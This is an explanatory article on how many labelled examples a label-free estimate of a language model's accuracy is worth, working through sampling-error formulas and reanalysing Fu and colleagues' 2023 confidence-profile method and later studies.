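# How many labelled examples a label-free accuracy estimate of a language model is worth

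## How the error of a labelled sample depends on its size

A language model's accuracy on a task is the share of the task's questions that it answers correctly. Measuring it usually requires a person to label each test question, either by supplying the right answer or by marking the model's answer right or wrong. Labels can be expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts for testing how well models understand legal documents, took long work by law students and reviews by experienced attorneys, at an estimated cost of around $2 million. That is nearly $4,000 a contract. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy without labelling the test set, and they often express the quality of such an estimate as the number of labelled examples that would have given one about as good.

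Suppose a developer has 1,000 customer questions and a model's answer to each, but no answer key. She could make a label-free estimate, which is an estimate of the model's accuracy on a test set without using correct answers for that set. For example, she could average the model's confidence in its answers, or have a second language model (a judge) mark them right or wrong. Or she could pay an expert to mark the answers to a random sample of the questions, and use the accuracy on that sample as her estimate for all 1,000. This is the labelled-sample baseline. Fu, Ye and colleagues call it the "oracle" in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023), and found that their own label-free method was about as good as marking 40 examples per task.

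The 40 in that result is a label equivalent: the number of randomly drawn labelled examples whose measured accuracy would have the same typical error as a given estimate. For the developer it works as a price. If her label-free estimate has a label equivalent of 40, and her expert can mark 40 answers in an afternoon, she may as well pay for the afternoon. At $4,000 a label she would think again. To arrive at such a figure one has to know how wrong a labelled sample tends to be, and for that a little sampling theory is enough. (The theory takes the expert's marks as correct, though human markers do disagree with one another.)

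### From sample size to error, and back

Suppose the expert marks n answers, drawn at random, and gives each a score of 1 or 0. Write p for the model's true accuracy. A single score lies 1 − p away from p when the answer is right, which happens with probability p, and lies p away when the answer is wrong, with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, or variance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of n scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n to get the measured accuracy divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error, the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated random samples:

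SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula with the measured accuracy in place of p, which is unknown in practice.

At a true accuracy of 70%, p(1 − p) is 0.21, and 40 labels give a standard error of √(0.21/40), or 7.2 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal curve, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points either way. A measured accuracy of 60% or 80% would therefore not be surprising.

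Many studies of label-free estimates report a different measure, the mean absolute error (MAE): the average size of the gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The two measures stand in a fixed ratio when errors are normal with mean zero. Averaging the absolute value of such an error over the bell curve gives its standard deviation times √(2/π), which is about 0.80. Hence

MAE = √(2/π) × √( p(1 − p) / n )

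and 40 labels at 70% accuracy have an MAE of 5.8 points. With 100 labels the MAE is 3.7.

| Labels, at 70% accuracy | Standard error | MAE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2 points | 5.8 points | ± 14.2 points |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.7 | ± 9.0 |
| 160 | 3.6 | 2.9 | ± 7.1 |
| 640 | 1.8 | 1.4 | ± 3.6 |

The error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it requires four times as many labels. Going from 40 labels to 160 reduces the MAE from 5.8 points to 2.9, and halving it again requires another 480 labels.

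A label-free estimate comes with no n of its own. What it has is an error, which a researcher can measure on tasks where the answers are known. The label equivalent follows from solving the formulas for n. If the researcher reports the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap, then

n = p(1 − p) / RMSE²

and if the report gives the MAE, then

n = (2/π) × p(1 − p) / MAE²

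with errors written as fractions, so that 5.8 points is 0.058. For a labelled sample the RMSE and the standard error are the same thing, since its errors average out to zero. A label-free estimate usually has some bias as well, the part of its error that does not shrink as more examples are used, and both formulas lump the bias in with the rest.

At 70% accuracy, treating an MAE of 5.8 points as an RMSE gives a label equivalent of 62 instead of 40, an overstatement by a factor of π/2. Modest improvements in error also look larger when converted to labels, because the label equivalent is inversely proportional to the square of the error. If a better method lowers the MAE by a tenth, from 5.8 points to 5.2, the label equivalent rises from 40 to 49.

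The conversion also depends on the accuracy itself. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.21 at 70% and 0.0475 at 95%. The scores of a model that is nearly always right hardly vary, so a few labels are enough to estimate its accuracy closely.

| True accuracy | Labels to match an MAE of 5.8 points | 3.7 points | 2.0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 116 | 398 |
| 70% | 40 | 98 | 334 |
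| 90% | 17 | 42 | 143 |
| 95% | 9 | 22 | 76 |

The same MAE of 5.8 points is worth 47 labels on a task where the model is right half the time and 9 labels on a task where it is right 95% of the time. At 95% accuracy the model's whole error rate is 5 points, so an estimate that is typically off by more than that is of little use. A label equivalent is therefore incomplete without the accuracy it assumes. A developer who does not know p might reasonably use 50% when she plans how many labels to buy, since that gives the largest n and errs on the safe side. But if she uses 50% to value a label-free estimate, she overstates how many labels it is worth.

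### Accuracy on the file and accuracy on the task

So far the supply of questions has been endless. The developer has 1,000. If all she wants to know is how many of those 1,000 answers are right, then marking every one of them leaves no sampling error at all, and marking 500 leaves less than the formula gives. Statisticians handle this with the finite-population correction, a reduction in sampling error when the sample is a large part of the test set being measured. For a sample of n from a file of N questions, the variance p(1 − p)/n shrinks by a factor of very nearly 1 − n/N, which turns it into p(1 − p) × (1/n − 1/N). Let n₀ be the label equivalent from the simple formula, for which the variance is p(1 − p)/n₀. Setting the two variances equal gives

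1/n = 1/n₀ + 1/N

where n is the number of labels that would do the same job on this particular file.

With N = 1,000 questions, the correction reduces a label equivalent of 40 to 38, a negligible change, but it reduces 400 to 286 and 1,000 to 500. With 100 questions, even the 40 falls to 29. Leaving out the correction always overstates how many labels the label-free estimate is worth, and the overstatement is largest for good estimates on small test sets.

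The correction applies if the developer wants to know the model's accuracy on the file itself, for example because the questions are a backlog that the model will process once. It doesn't apply if the questions stand for those that customers will send next year, because the file is then itself a sample, and marking all 1,000 answers still leaves a standard error of 1.4 points at 70% accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, calls the first quantity "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The usual interval, built from the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, as NIST shows on GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions. Two models can differ significantly on the file without differing significantly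 on the task. Fu and colleagues measured their estimates against accuracy on the full test set, which is benchmark accuracy, so a comparison with their numbers should use the correction.

A language model may also answer the same question differently on another run, which adds to the error. Miller splits the variance of a score into one part due to the choice of questions and another due to the randomness of a single run. In his worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The choice of questions then contributes 1/12 to the variance and the randomness of the run contributes 1/6, or two thirds of the total. If the developer wants the model's average performance on her 1,000 questions over many runs, marking one answer to each question still leaves a standard error of 1.3 points in this example.

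When the label is a reference answer, as with multiple-choice questions, researchers can use one label to mark any number of runs. In Miller's example, two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and more runs can cut it by at most two thirds. At that limit, 40 labelled questions give as precise an estimate as 120 with a single run each. When an expert must read every answer, each new run needs another label, so rerunning no longer saves labels. Researchers usually compute label equivalents assuming one run per question. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that governs how random its choice of words is. Doing so changes the behaviour under study, and in one of his examples it triples the variance that rerunning cannot remove.

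### Graded scores and related questions

The product p(1 − p) is the variance of a score that can only be 0 or 1, but many tasks give partial credit. Fu and colleagues, for example, score their open-ended questions with F1, a common measure for short written answers that runs from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision (how much of the model's answer appears in the reference answer) with recall (how much of the reference answer the model produced). For the average of such scores, the researcher has to calculate the variance from the scores, as the sum of squared distances from their mean divided by n − 1, and use it in place of p(1 − p) in every formula above.

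Apart from the trivial effect of dividing by n − 1, the measured variance can never exceed the mean times one minus the mean. This is because a score between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its own square, so the average squared score cannot exceed the mean. The two are equal only if every score is 0 or 1. If half the answers score 1, two fifths score 0.5 and a tenth score 0, the mean is 0.7, as before, but the variance is 0.11 instead of 0.21, and an MAE of 5.8 points is worth 21 labels instead of 40. Miller found the mistake of applying the 0-or-1 formula to graded scores in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, where it will tend to make the error bars too wide.

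Some F1 scores are computed from totals over the whole sample, not averaged over questions. In a detection task, such as finding the contracts that contain a certain clause, the researcher counts hits, misses and false alarms and computes a single F1 from the totals, so there is no per-question variance from which to calculate the error. Bowyer and colleagues treat the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections) as draws from unknown proportions, simulate proportions that could plausibly have produced them, and compute F1 for each simulated set. The spread of the results gives the interval. In their simulations, this interval contained the true value about as often as it should, while intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws from the sample, contained it too rarely.

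Independence is the other assumption that real test sets break. Reading-comprehension tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage is likely to miss them all. Suppose the questions come in clusters of m and the scores within a cluster have correlation ρ. Each score then shares some of its error with m − 1 neighbours, and the variance of the mean grows by a factor called the design effect:

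design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated questions that would carry the same information. In Miller's measurements of Anthropic's models on MGSM, which poses 250 grade-school mathematics problems in ten languages each, the standard error that allows for the clusters was 1.88 times the naive one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 3.5, so MGSM's 2,500 questions carry about as much information as 700 unrelated ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05, which gives an effective sample size of about 1,000.

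How much correlation between questions increases the developer's standard error depends on how she draws her sample. Suppose her 1,000 questions concern 100 documents, ten questions to each, with the same correlation as in MGSM. If she picks 40 questions at random from the whole file, few of them will share a document. Her standard error for accuracy on the task rises from 7.2 points to about 7.6, and for accuracy on the file it does not rise. It would be less work for the expert to read four documents and mark all ten answers on each, but those 40 labels would carry the full design effect. They would be worth about 11 independent labels, and the standard error would be close to 14 points. A label equivalent counts labels drawn singly at random, so it is not comparable with a number of labels collected by the document.

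### Small samples and near-perfect scores

The formula for the standard error holds for a sample of any size, but the normal curve is a poor approximation in small samples. This makes the multiplier of 1.96 inaccurate and, to a lesser degree, the factor √(2/π). Using the measured accuracy in place of the true one adds to the inaccuracy.

With only eight labels, the 95% interval can have zero width or include impossible accuracies. The developer can measure only nine values, from 0 of 8 to 8 of 8. If all eight answers are right, the measured accuracy is 1, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/8) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This result is common for a good model, since one with a true accuracy of 95% gets all eight right about two times in three. With seven right, the interval runs from 65% to 110%. Bowyer and colleagues show that the interval extends below 0% or above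 100% whenever the measured accuracy, or one minus it, is below 1/(1 + n/z²), where z is 1.96. For n = 8 that threshold is 0.32, so only three of the nine possible results (three, four or five right) give an interval that has some width and stays between 0% and 100%.

Adding labels helps less than expected when accuracy is high. At n = 100 the threshold is still 0.037, so a model that gets 97 answers right has an interval that extends past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated test results for each, and counted how often the interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

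Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a similar test and found lower coverage: 69% with 15 questions, 80% with 30, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100. The two studies differ at least partly because of the accuracies they chose. More than half of Arawjo's twelve simulated pass rates lie within ten points of 0% or 100%, where the normal approximation is weakest. When he drew small samples from real benchmark results, coverage was 85% with 15 questions and 95% with 100. The textbook interval is adequate for a middling model with a hundred labels, but not for a very good model with fifteen.

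Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores, and it requires no extra computation. The textbook method calculates the standard error at the measured accuracy. Wilson's method calculates it at each possible true accuracy and keeps the accuracies for which the measured value lies within 1.96 standard errors. For eight right out of eight, the interval runs from 8/(8 + 1.96²), or 68%, to 100%. For seven out of eight, it runs from 53% to 98%. In Arawjo's simulations, the Wilson interval's average coverage stayed at about 95% for every sample size from 15 to 100. Bowyer and colleagues find a Bayesian interval equally acceptable. It starts by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely, and for eight out of eight it runs from 66% to 99.7%. For graded scores, Arawjo prefers an interval computed on a log-odds scale, which keeps it between 0 and 1. He warns against bootstrap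 intervals for fewer than 100 questions, because resampling eight right answers can only produce right answers, which gives an interval of zero width.

The two papers differ on how few labels are too few. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a cut-off because they say it would depend too much on the case, and they recommend using the better intervals at every sample size. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for samples of fewer than 15 items.

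With small samples, the normal formula is more accurate for label equivalents than for intervals. For eight labels at 70% accuracy, it gives an MAE of 12.9 points, while the exact binomial calculation gives 13.3. The gap is wider when accuracy is close to 100%. In the table above, an MAE of 5.8 points at 95% accuracy is equivalent to 9 labels, but the exact MAE of 9 labels is 6.3 points, and it takes ten or eleven labels to reach 5.8.

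According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals but don't recommend methods for small samples. He also cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers reported any statistics. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to weigh the number of test items and runs against their budget, and to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. That sample is also labelled, so the error of the check depends on its size in the same way. If an automated judge agrees with the human marker on 36 of 40 answers, the Wilson interval for its true agreement rate runs from 77% to 96%.

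## The 2023 study that put its estimate at 40 labelled examples

Fu and colleagues took their labelled-sample baseline from earlier work on ranking models. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) considered a developer who wants to know which of several trained models will do best on an unfamiliar kind of data and can label about ten examples of it. They used test sets that other researchers had designed to expose models that take shortcuts. PAWS, for example, pairs sentences that contain the same words in a different order, and the task is to decide whether they mean the same. In HANS, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two share most of their words. For each pair of models, Singhal and colleagues drew ten labelled examples at random several hundred times and counted how often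 each method ranked the better model first.

Comparing the models by their accuracy on the ten examples gave the right order 89% of the time on PAWS, and 91% and 82% on two parts of HANS. Comparing them by average confidence gave the right order 9%, 40% and 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On PAWS, the more confident of two models was nearly always the worse one, probably because a model that relies on a shortcut gives confident wrong answers to questions designed to make that shortcut fail. Singhal and colleagues tried to beat the ten labels by examining which words most influenced each model's answers. They narrowly succeeded (91%, 91% and 87%), but they needed a different indicator for each test set, designed around a weakness they already knew about.

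Ten labels could rank the models well, despite a standard error of 14.5 points at 70% accuracy, because the models were far apart. Those for PAWS had true accuracies from 35% to 91%. When Singhal and colleagues compared models of different designs, whose accuracies were mostly closer together, ten labels gave the right order only 61% of the time. For two models with accuracies of 70% and 72% on PAWS, the figure was 55%.

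A year later, Fu and colleagues used the same kind of sample to judge estimates of the accuracy itself, for one model on a new task. They studied in-context learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples into the prompt and the model does the task without further training. This method is useful because it needs only a handful of labels, and the user loses most of that benefit if they must then label several hundred test questions to find out whether it works.

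### From confidence scores to an accuracy estimate

Fu and colleagues' method begins by scoring the model's confidence in each of its answers. In a multiple-choice question, the model gives each option's letter a probability, and the score is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total for all the letters. If the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the model answers A with a confidence of 0.30/0.50, or 60%. For open-ended questions, which have no list of options, the score is the sum of −log p over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, where p is the probability the model gave each token, so a lower sum means higher confidence.

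Fu and colleagues then sort the scores for all the questions and keep the values at evenly spaced positions. With 1,000 questions and 100 positions, that means keeping about every tenth score. They call the distribution of scores a "confidence profile". The list of percentiles preserves information that an average would lose. For example, a model that is 65% sure of every answer has the same average confidence as one that is certain of half its answers and 30% sure of the rest, but their profiles are very different.

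The researchers used a small regression model to predict accuracy from a profile. To fit it, they ran the same language model on other tasks with known answers and recorded the profile and true accuracy for each. They tried three kinds of regression model. The nearest-neighbour model predicts from the accuracies of the three known profiles most similar to the new one. The other two were a small neural network and XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it.

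A developer with 1,000 unlabelled customer questions would run her language model on them, compute the profile and get the regression model's prediction. The only labelled examples she needs from her own task are the three to five worked examples in the prompt. She also needs other tasks, typically with at least 100 labelled examples each. Public benchmarks can provide these free, but she has to assume that confidence and accuracy are related in the same way on her own questions.

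Fu and colleagues compared this method with three simpler ways of using confidence, and with the average accuracy on the other tasks, which ignores the new task. The simplest confidence method takes the model's average confidence as the estimate. This is correct if the model is well calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and so on at every level.

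Temperature scaling is meant to correct poor calibration. It divides the model's raw scores for the options by a single number, the temperature τ, before converting them into probabilities. A τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Fu and colleagues chose the τ that brought average confidence closest to accuracy on the other tasks. They searched only between 1 and 3, so the adjustment could lower confidence but not raise it.

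Average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method first tested on image classifiers, uses a task with known answers to set a confidence cut-off, chosen so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy on that task. The estimate for a new task is the share of its answers above the same cut-off. Fu and colleagues computed one estimate from each known task and averaged them.

### Ninety-one datasets and four models

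The experiment used four language models from Meta: OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B, from 2022, and LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, from early 2023. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Fu and colleagues left out models that had gone through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, because these might have seen the test questions in training. They noted that tuning might also damage calibration.

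The 91 datasets fell into three collections. The first was 57 MMLU subjects, such as anatomy and international law, with multiple-choice exam questions. The second was 21 datasets of other multiple-choice questions, many of them about common sense or a short text. The third was 13 datasets of closed-book questions, which the model answers from memory in its own words. The researchers scored these answers with F1. They tested four models on each collection, which gave twelve settings.

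For each MMLU subject, the researchers tried 150 prompts (30 sets of worked examples, each in five wordings), and for each of the other datasets they tried 60. That makes 4 × (57 × 150 + 34 × 60), or 42,360 measurements of accuracy, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. Most of these measurements repeat the same questions with a different prompt, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. How well the method works on a new task depends on the number of tasks, and the closed-book collection had 13.

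Fu and colleagues divided each collection into five parts, trained the regression model on four and tested it on the fifth, and then rotated the parts. They kept all prompts for a dataset on the same side of the split. However, closely related datasets, such as the middle-school and high-school versions of the reading test RACE, could still end up on opposite sides. A developer with an unusual task may not have such a close match among her known tasks.

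To express the errors as numbers of labels, the researchers measured accuracy on random labelled samples of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 questions and calculated the MAE for each size. For each setting, they then recorded the largest sample size whose MAE the label-free estimate matched. For instance, an error between those for 32 and 64 labels counts as 32. The table gives the result for the best of the three regression models in each setting. Its last column, which is not in the paper, estimates the label equivalent without rounding down.

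| Model and tasks | Average accuracy | MAE of best estimate | Labels matched | MAE of that many labels | Without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | 31% | 5.42 points | 32 | 5.82 points | 35 |
| LLaMA-7B, other multiple-choice | 39% | 5.22 | 32 | 6.44 | 48 |
| LLaMA-7B, closed-book | 24% | 6.32 | 16 | 7.06 | 20 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 46% | 5.00 | 32 | 6.18 | 42 |
| LLaMA-13B, other multiple-choice | 50% | 11.04 | 8 | 13.44 | 12 |
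| LLaMA-13B, closed-book | 29% | 8.08 | 8 | 10.82 | 14 |
| OPT-6.7B, MMLU | 27% | 3.76 | 32 | 5.58 | 51 |
| OPT-6.7B, other multiple-choice | 33% | 2.60 | 128 | 2.76 | 142 |
| OPT-6.7B, closed-book | 18% | 6.46 | 16 | 6.50 | 16 |
| OPT-13B, MMLU | 27% | 4.54 | 32 | 5.58 | 42 |
| OPT-13B, other multiple-choice | 34% | 2.54 | 128 | 2.76 | 148 |
| OPT-13B, closed-book | 19% | 5.84 | 16 | 6.70 | 21 |

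The method beat all its simpler competitors in eight of the twelve settings, with an error on average 24% lower than the best competitor's. (Fu and colleagues give seven in the abstract published in the conference proceedings, but the table supports eight.) That reduction in error is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as many labels.

ATC did worst of the competing methods, with errors of 20 to 38 points in every setting. Average confidence was off by 5 to 13 points on the multiple-choice tasks. Temperature scaling, which applies a single correction learned on other tasks, greatly reduced the error for the OPT models. For OPT-13B on the non-MMLU tasks, the error fell from 7.1 points to 2.7, which also matches the error of an estimate from 128 labelled examples. For LLaMA-13B on MMLU, however, temperature scaling increased the error from 5.1 points to 14.1.

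### Checking the baselines against the formula

The measured errors of the labelled samples agree fairly well with the sampling formulas. LLaMA-13B averaged 50% accuracy on the non-MMLU multiple-choice tasks, where the formula gives an MAE of 14.1 points for 8 labels and the measured MAE was 13.4. The paper's appendix reports an MAE of 9.3 points for 16 labels, so doubling the labels divided the error by 1.45, close to the expected √2.

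For 128 labels and OPT-13B's accuracy of 34%, the formula gives an error of 3.3 points, or 3.1 after the finite-population correction for 1,000 questions. The measured error is 2.8. Part of the remaining gap arises because the formula is applied to the average accuracy across tasks. When accuracy differs between tasks, the average of p(1 − p) is smaller than its value at the average accuracy. The formula is for right-or-wrong scores, so it overestimates the error by more in the closed-book settings, which use F1. For 16 labels with LLaMA-7B, it gives 8.5 points, while the measured error is 7.1.

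The finite-population correction also explains why Fu and colleagues' table credits the label-free estimate for OPT-6.7B on MMLU with only 32 labels. The estimate has an error of 3.76 points, compared with 5.58 for 32 labels. With an endless supply of questions, 64 labels would have an error of 5.58/√2, or 3.95 points, and the estimate would match them. But many MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions, so 64 labels cover most of the test set, and their error falls to about 2.9 points.

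The last column of the table makes use of the same correction. If e is the MAE of the label-free estimate, e₀ the MAE of a sample of n₀ labels, and N the number of test questions, the label equivalent n satisfies

1/n − 1/N = (1/n₀ − 1/N) × (e/e₀)²

The calculation uses N = 100 for MMLU and N = 1,000 for the other datasets. Some MMLU subjects have more than 100 questions, so the four MMLU entries are a little low.

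### What the average of 40 consists of

Fu and colleagues don't show how they calculated their average of 40 labels per task, but the twelve entries under "labels matched" add up to 480, which gives a mean of 40. The two settings with 128 labels each account for 256 of the 480, and the mean of the other ten is 22.

If a developer buys the same number of labels for each kind of task, the harmonic mean of the label equivalents is the right average, because that many labels per task would match the average variance of the label-free estimates. Suppose two tasks have label equivalents of 8 and 128. The variance of a labelled sample is proportional to 1/n, and the average of 1/8 and 1/128 is about 1/15, so the harmonic mean is about 15. It depends mostly on the tasks where the label-free estimate is poor. The arithmetic mean, 68, would be the right average if she bought just enough labels for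 each task to match its label-free estimate, but she could not do this without knowing beforehand how good each estimate was.

The following averages were calculated from the paper's results and do not appear in it. The harmonic mean assumes that scores vary about equally in all twelve settings.

| Average over the twelve settings | As rounded by Fu and colleagues | Without rounding |
|---|---|---|
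| Arithmetic mean | 40 | 49 |
| Median | 32 | 38 |
| Geometric mean | 27 | 35 |
| Harmonic mean | 20 | 27 |

The rounding understates Fu and colleagues' result, since it counts an estimate worth 60 labels as 32. Without rounding, the arithmetic mean rises to 49, but the harmonic mean is still only 27. Weighting each dataset equally, instead of each setting, changes the rounded mean only slightly, to 39.

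Choosing the best of three regression models in each setting works in the method's favour, because the choice requires knowing the true accuracies. The size of this advantage depends on which model the developer would have picked in advance. With XGBoost throughout, the rounded mean is 39, so she would lose almost nothing. With nearest neighbours it is 27, and with the neural network 15. (These figures use the sampling formula to fill in baseline errors that the paper does not print.)

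The gap between XGBoost and nearest neighbours comes mostly from the rounding. Their average errors are almost the same, at 5.88 and 5.94 points. But for OPT-13B on the non-MMLU multiple-choice tasks, nearest neighbours had an error of 2.78 points, while estimating from 128 labels gave an error of 2.76. That 0.02-point difference lowers the nearest-neighbour score from 128 labels to 64.

Such a difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the results. XGBoost's reported error in this setting is 2.54 points, with a standard deviation of 1.16. If that is the spread over the five parts of the collection, the standard error is about 0.5 points, and errors within one standard error of 2.54 correspond to between 107 and 215 labels.

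In both settings worth 128 labels, the language model was also probably guessing. Of the 21 datasets in this collection, six offer two answer options, three offer three, nine offer four, two offer five and one offers eight. Blind guessing would therefore score 32% on average, and the OPT models scored 33% and 34%. The accuracy of blind guessing would also have a standard deviation of 12 points across the datasets, the same as Fu and colleagues report for OPT-13B.

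Knowing how many options each question had was thus nearly enough to estimate accuracy in these settings. The confidence profile reveals that number, because the most probable of k options always has at least 1/k of the probability, and a model with no idea of the answer will often be close to that minimum. This would also explain why temperature scaling did so well here, as it pushes average confidence down towards 1/k. But the developer can count the options herself, and she has little reason to estimate the accuracy of a model that is guessing.

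On the same 21 datasets, the label equivalent was lower for the more accurate models. LLaMA-7B, with an average accuracy of 39%, had a label equivalent of 48 before rounding, while LLaMA-13B, with 50%, had a label equivalent of 12. The label equivalent did not decline in this way on MMLU, where it was between 35 and 51 for all four models, even though the OPT models' accuracy was also close to the 25% that guessing would give.

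### More unlabelled questions, and a choice of prompts

The method needs no answers for the new task, so a developer who adds questions only has to run the language model on them. Fu and colleagues measured the benefit for OPT-13B on the non-MMLU multiple-choice tasks, using XGBoost. The MAE fell from 3.92 points with 200 unlabelled questions per task to 2.56 with 1,000. By the same conversion as before, this raises the label equivalent from about 68 to about 146. Varying the number of percentiles in the profile from 20 to 100 made hardly any difference.

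Most of the reduction in error came by 400 questions, when the error was about 3.0 points. It was 2.8 with 600 questions and just under 2.7 with 800. If it were all sampling error, five times as many questions would have reduced it from 3.92 points to 1.75. The figures fit a curve in which the squared error is a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the number of questions. On this curve, the error levels off at about 2.1 points. That remainder is bias, caused by differences between tasks in how confidence relates to accuracy.

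Fu and colleagues also tried replacing the confidence scores with the model's hidden states, its internal numerical representation of each question. Averaged over all settings and regression models, the MAE was 8.3 points with hidden states, 6.3 with confidence scores and 7.4 with both. The regression models had so few tasks to learn from that additional inputs seem to have given them more chances to pick up accidental patterns.

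A label-free estimate can also be used to choose between prompts, since their wording and worked examples affect accuracy. For each dataset, the researchers picked the prompt with the highest accuracy as estimated by XGBoost. The chosen prompt beat the average prompt in only seven of the twelve settings, and on average it delivered 15.6% of the improvement that the best prompt would have given. An error that is the same for all prompts on a task cancels out when the prompts are compared, so the poor result indicates that the estimate captures little of the difference in accuracy between them.

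Forty labels would not have reliably separated prompts whose accuracies differ by a few points. If two prompts lead to different results on a fifth of the questions, the difference in accuracy measured on 40 labelled questions has a standard error of about 7 points. But with reference answers the developer can score all her prompts on the same 40 questions, and add more questions when two prompts have similar scores. The label equivalents in the table are for estimates of a single accuracy and do not apply to comparisons between prompts.

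### Later models

No study appears to have repeated this comparison with labelled samples on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up, *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), tested twelve label-free methods, including those of Fu and colleagues, on ten datasets. Its main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from 2024. It reports mean absolute error but doesn't compare the methods with estimates from labelled samples.

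Average confidence did much worse than in 2023. On MMLU it was off by 17.8 points, compared with 5.1 to 8.4 points for the four older models. The Llama 3 model's accuracy on MMLU was 61%, and at that accuracy an MAE of 17.8 points is worth about five labels. Over all ten datasets the average error was 28.7 points, and temperature scaling only reduced it to 19.2. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Fu and colleagues had feared that instruction tuning would damage calibration in this way. The errors were largest, at 38 to 68 points, on three datasets where the model writes out its answer. Hu and colleagues had to rescale the confidence score for these answers to run from 0 to 1, because it has no natural scale, so overconfidence may not be the only cause.

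Regression on the confidence profile had an average error of 3.4 to 3.9 points with three of the four regression models they tried, and 9.7 with the fourth, a neural network. Most of these errors are smaller than those of 2023, but the test was easier because the regression models in the main experiment learned from labelled questions from the same dataset as the test questions, while Fu and colleagues had used only other datasets. This change probably also explains why ATC's error fell to 4.4 points. Even with this advantage, the profile did only about as well as using the average accuracy on the training questions as the estimate, which was off by 3.5 points.

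When Hu and colleagues trained the methods on one dataset and tested them on another, the best method's error ranged from 3 to 26 points, depending on the pair of datasets. Switching between film reviews and Amazon product reviews added little error. The largest errors came from switching between SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of reading questions that seem similar. So a developer can't be sure of a small error even if her known tasks seem similar to her new one.

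*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) tries to correct overconfidence without labels. It uses the version of the model from before the later training, which tends to be better calibrated, as a guide to how confident the finished model should be. Simply matching the two versions' confidence makes the finished model underconfident. The paper traces this to questions on which the two versions disagree, because the earlier version's confidence then refers to its own answer, which is less often right. An accuracy estimate based on average confidence would therefore be too low instead of too high.

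Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, extend the regression approach to models that were not used to fit the estimator. Fu and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each language model, which meant running every new model on all the known tasks. Pham and colleagues train one estimator on a pool of reference models and adapt it to a new model with a short list of model-specific numbers. They apply it to image classification and to the translation of questions into database queries, and judge it by MAE. Its inputs describe how the new questions differ from the model's training data, and few developers of large language models publish that data.

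*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) combines a model's confidence with human checks on some of its answers. The experiments simulate these checks on multiple-choice benchmarks with known answers, under the assumptions that the checked answers are representative and the human labels contain no errors. The paper presents its break-even points between human and automated checking as guidance for planning, because the real costs may differ from those it assumes.

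## What a guess that reads no test data is worth

Fu and colleagues compared their method with one that ignores the new task. It uses the language model's average accuracy on the known tasks as the estimate for every new one. A developer could therefore make this estimate before collecting any customer questions.

On the MMLU subjects, this constant guess had a lower error than the best trained regression for three of the four models: 5.26 points against 5.42 for LLaMA-7B, 3.48 against 3.76 for OPT-6.7B, and 4.28 against 4.54 for OPT-13B. For these three models, the guess and the regression each matched the error of an estimate from 32 labelled examples. The regression did better only for LLaMA-13B, with an error of 5.00 points against 9.90 for the guess.

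### Why the average did so well

The guess is wrong on each task by the distance between that task's accuracy and the average. Over many tasks, its root mean squared error is therefore the standard deviation of accuracy across tasks, t, apart from a small error in the average itself. Putting t into the formula for the label equivalent gives

n = p(1 − p) / t²

where p is the average accuracy. OPT-6.7B averaged 26.7% on MMLU with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the guess is worth 0.196/0.00195, or about 100 labels. That figure assumes an endless supply of questions. For a subject with 100 test questions, the finite-population correction reduces it to 50, which Fu and colleagues round down to 32.

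The last two columns of the table are calculated from the measured errors, with the same conversion as the unrounded label equivalents in the previous section.

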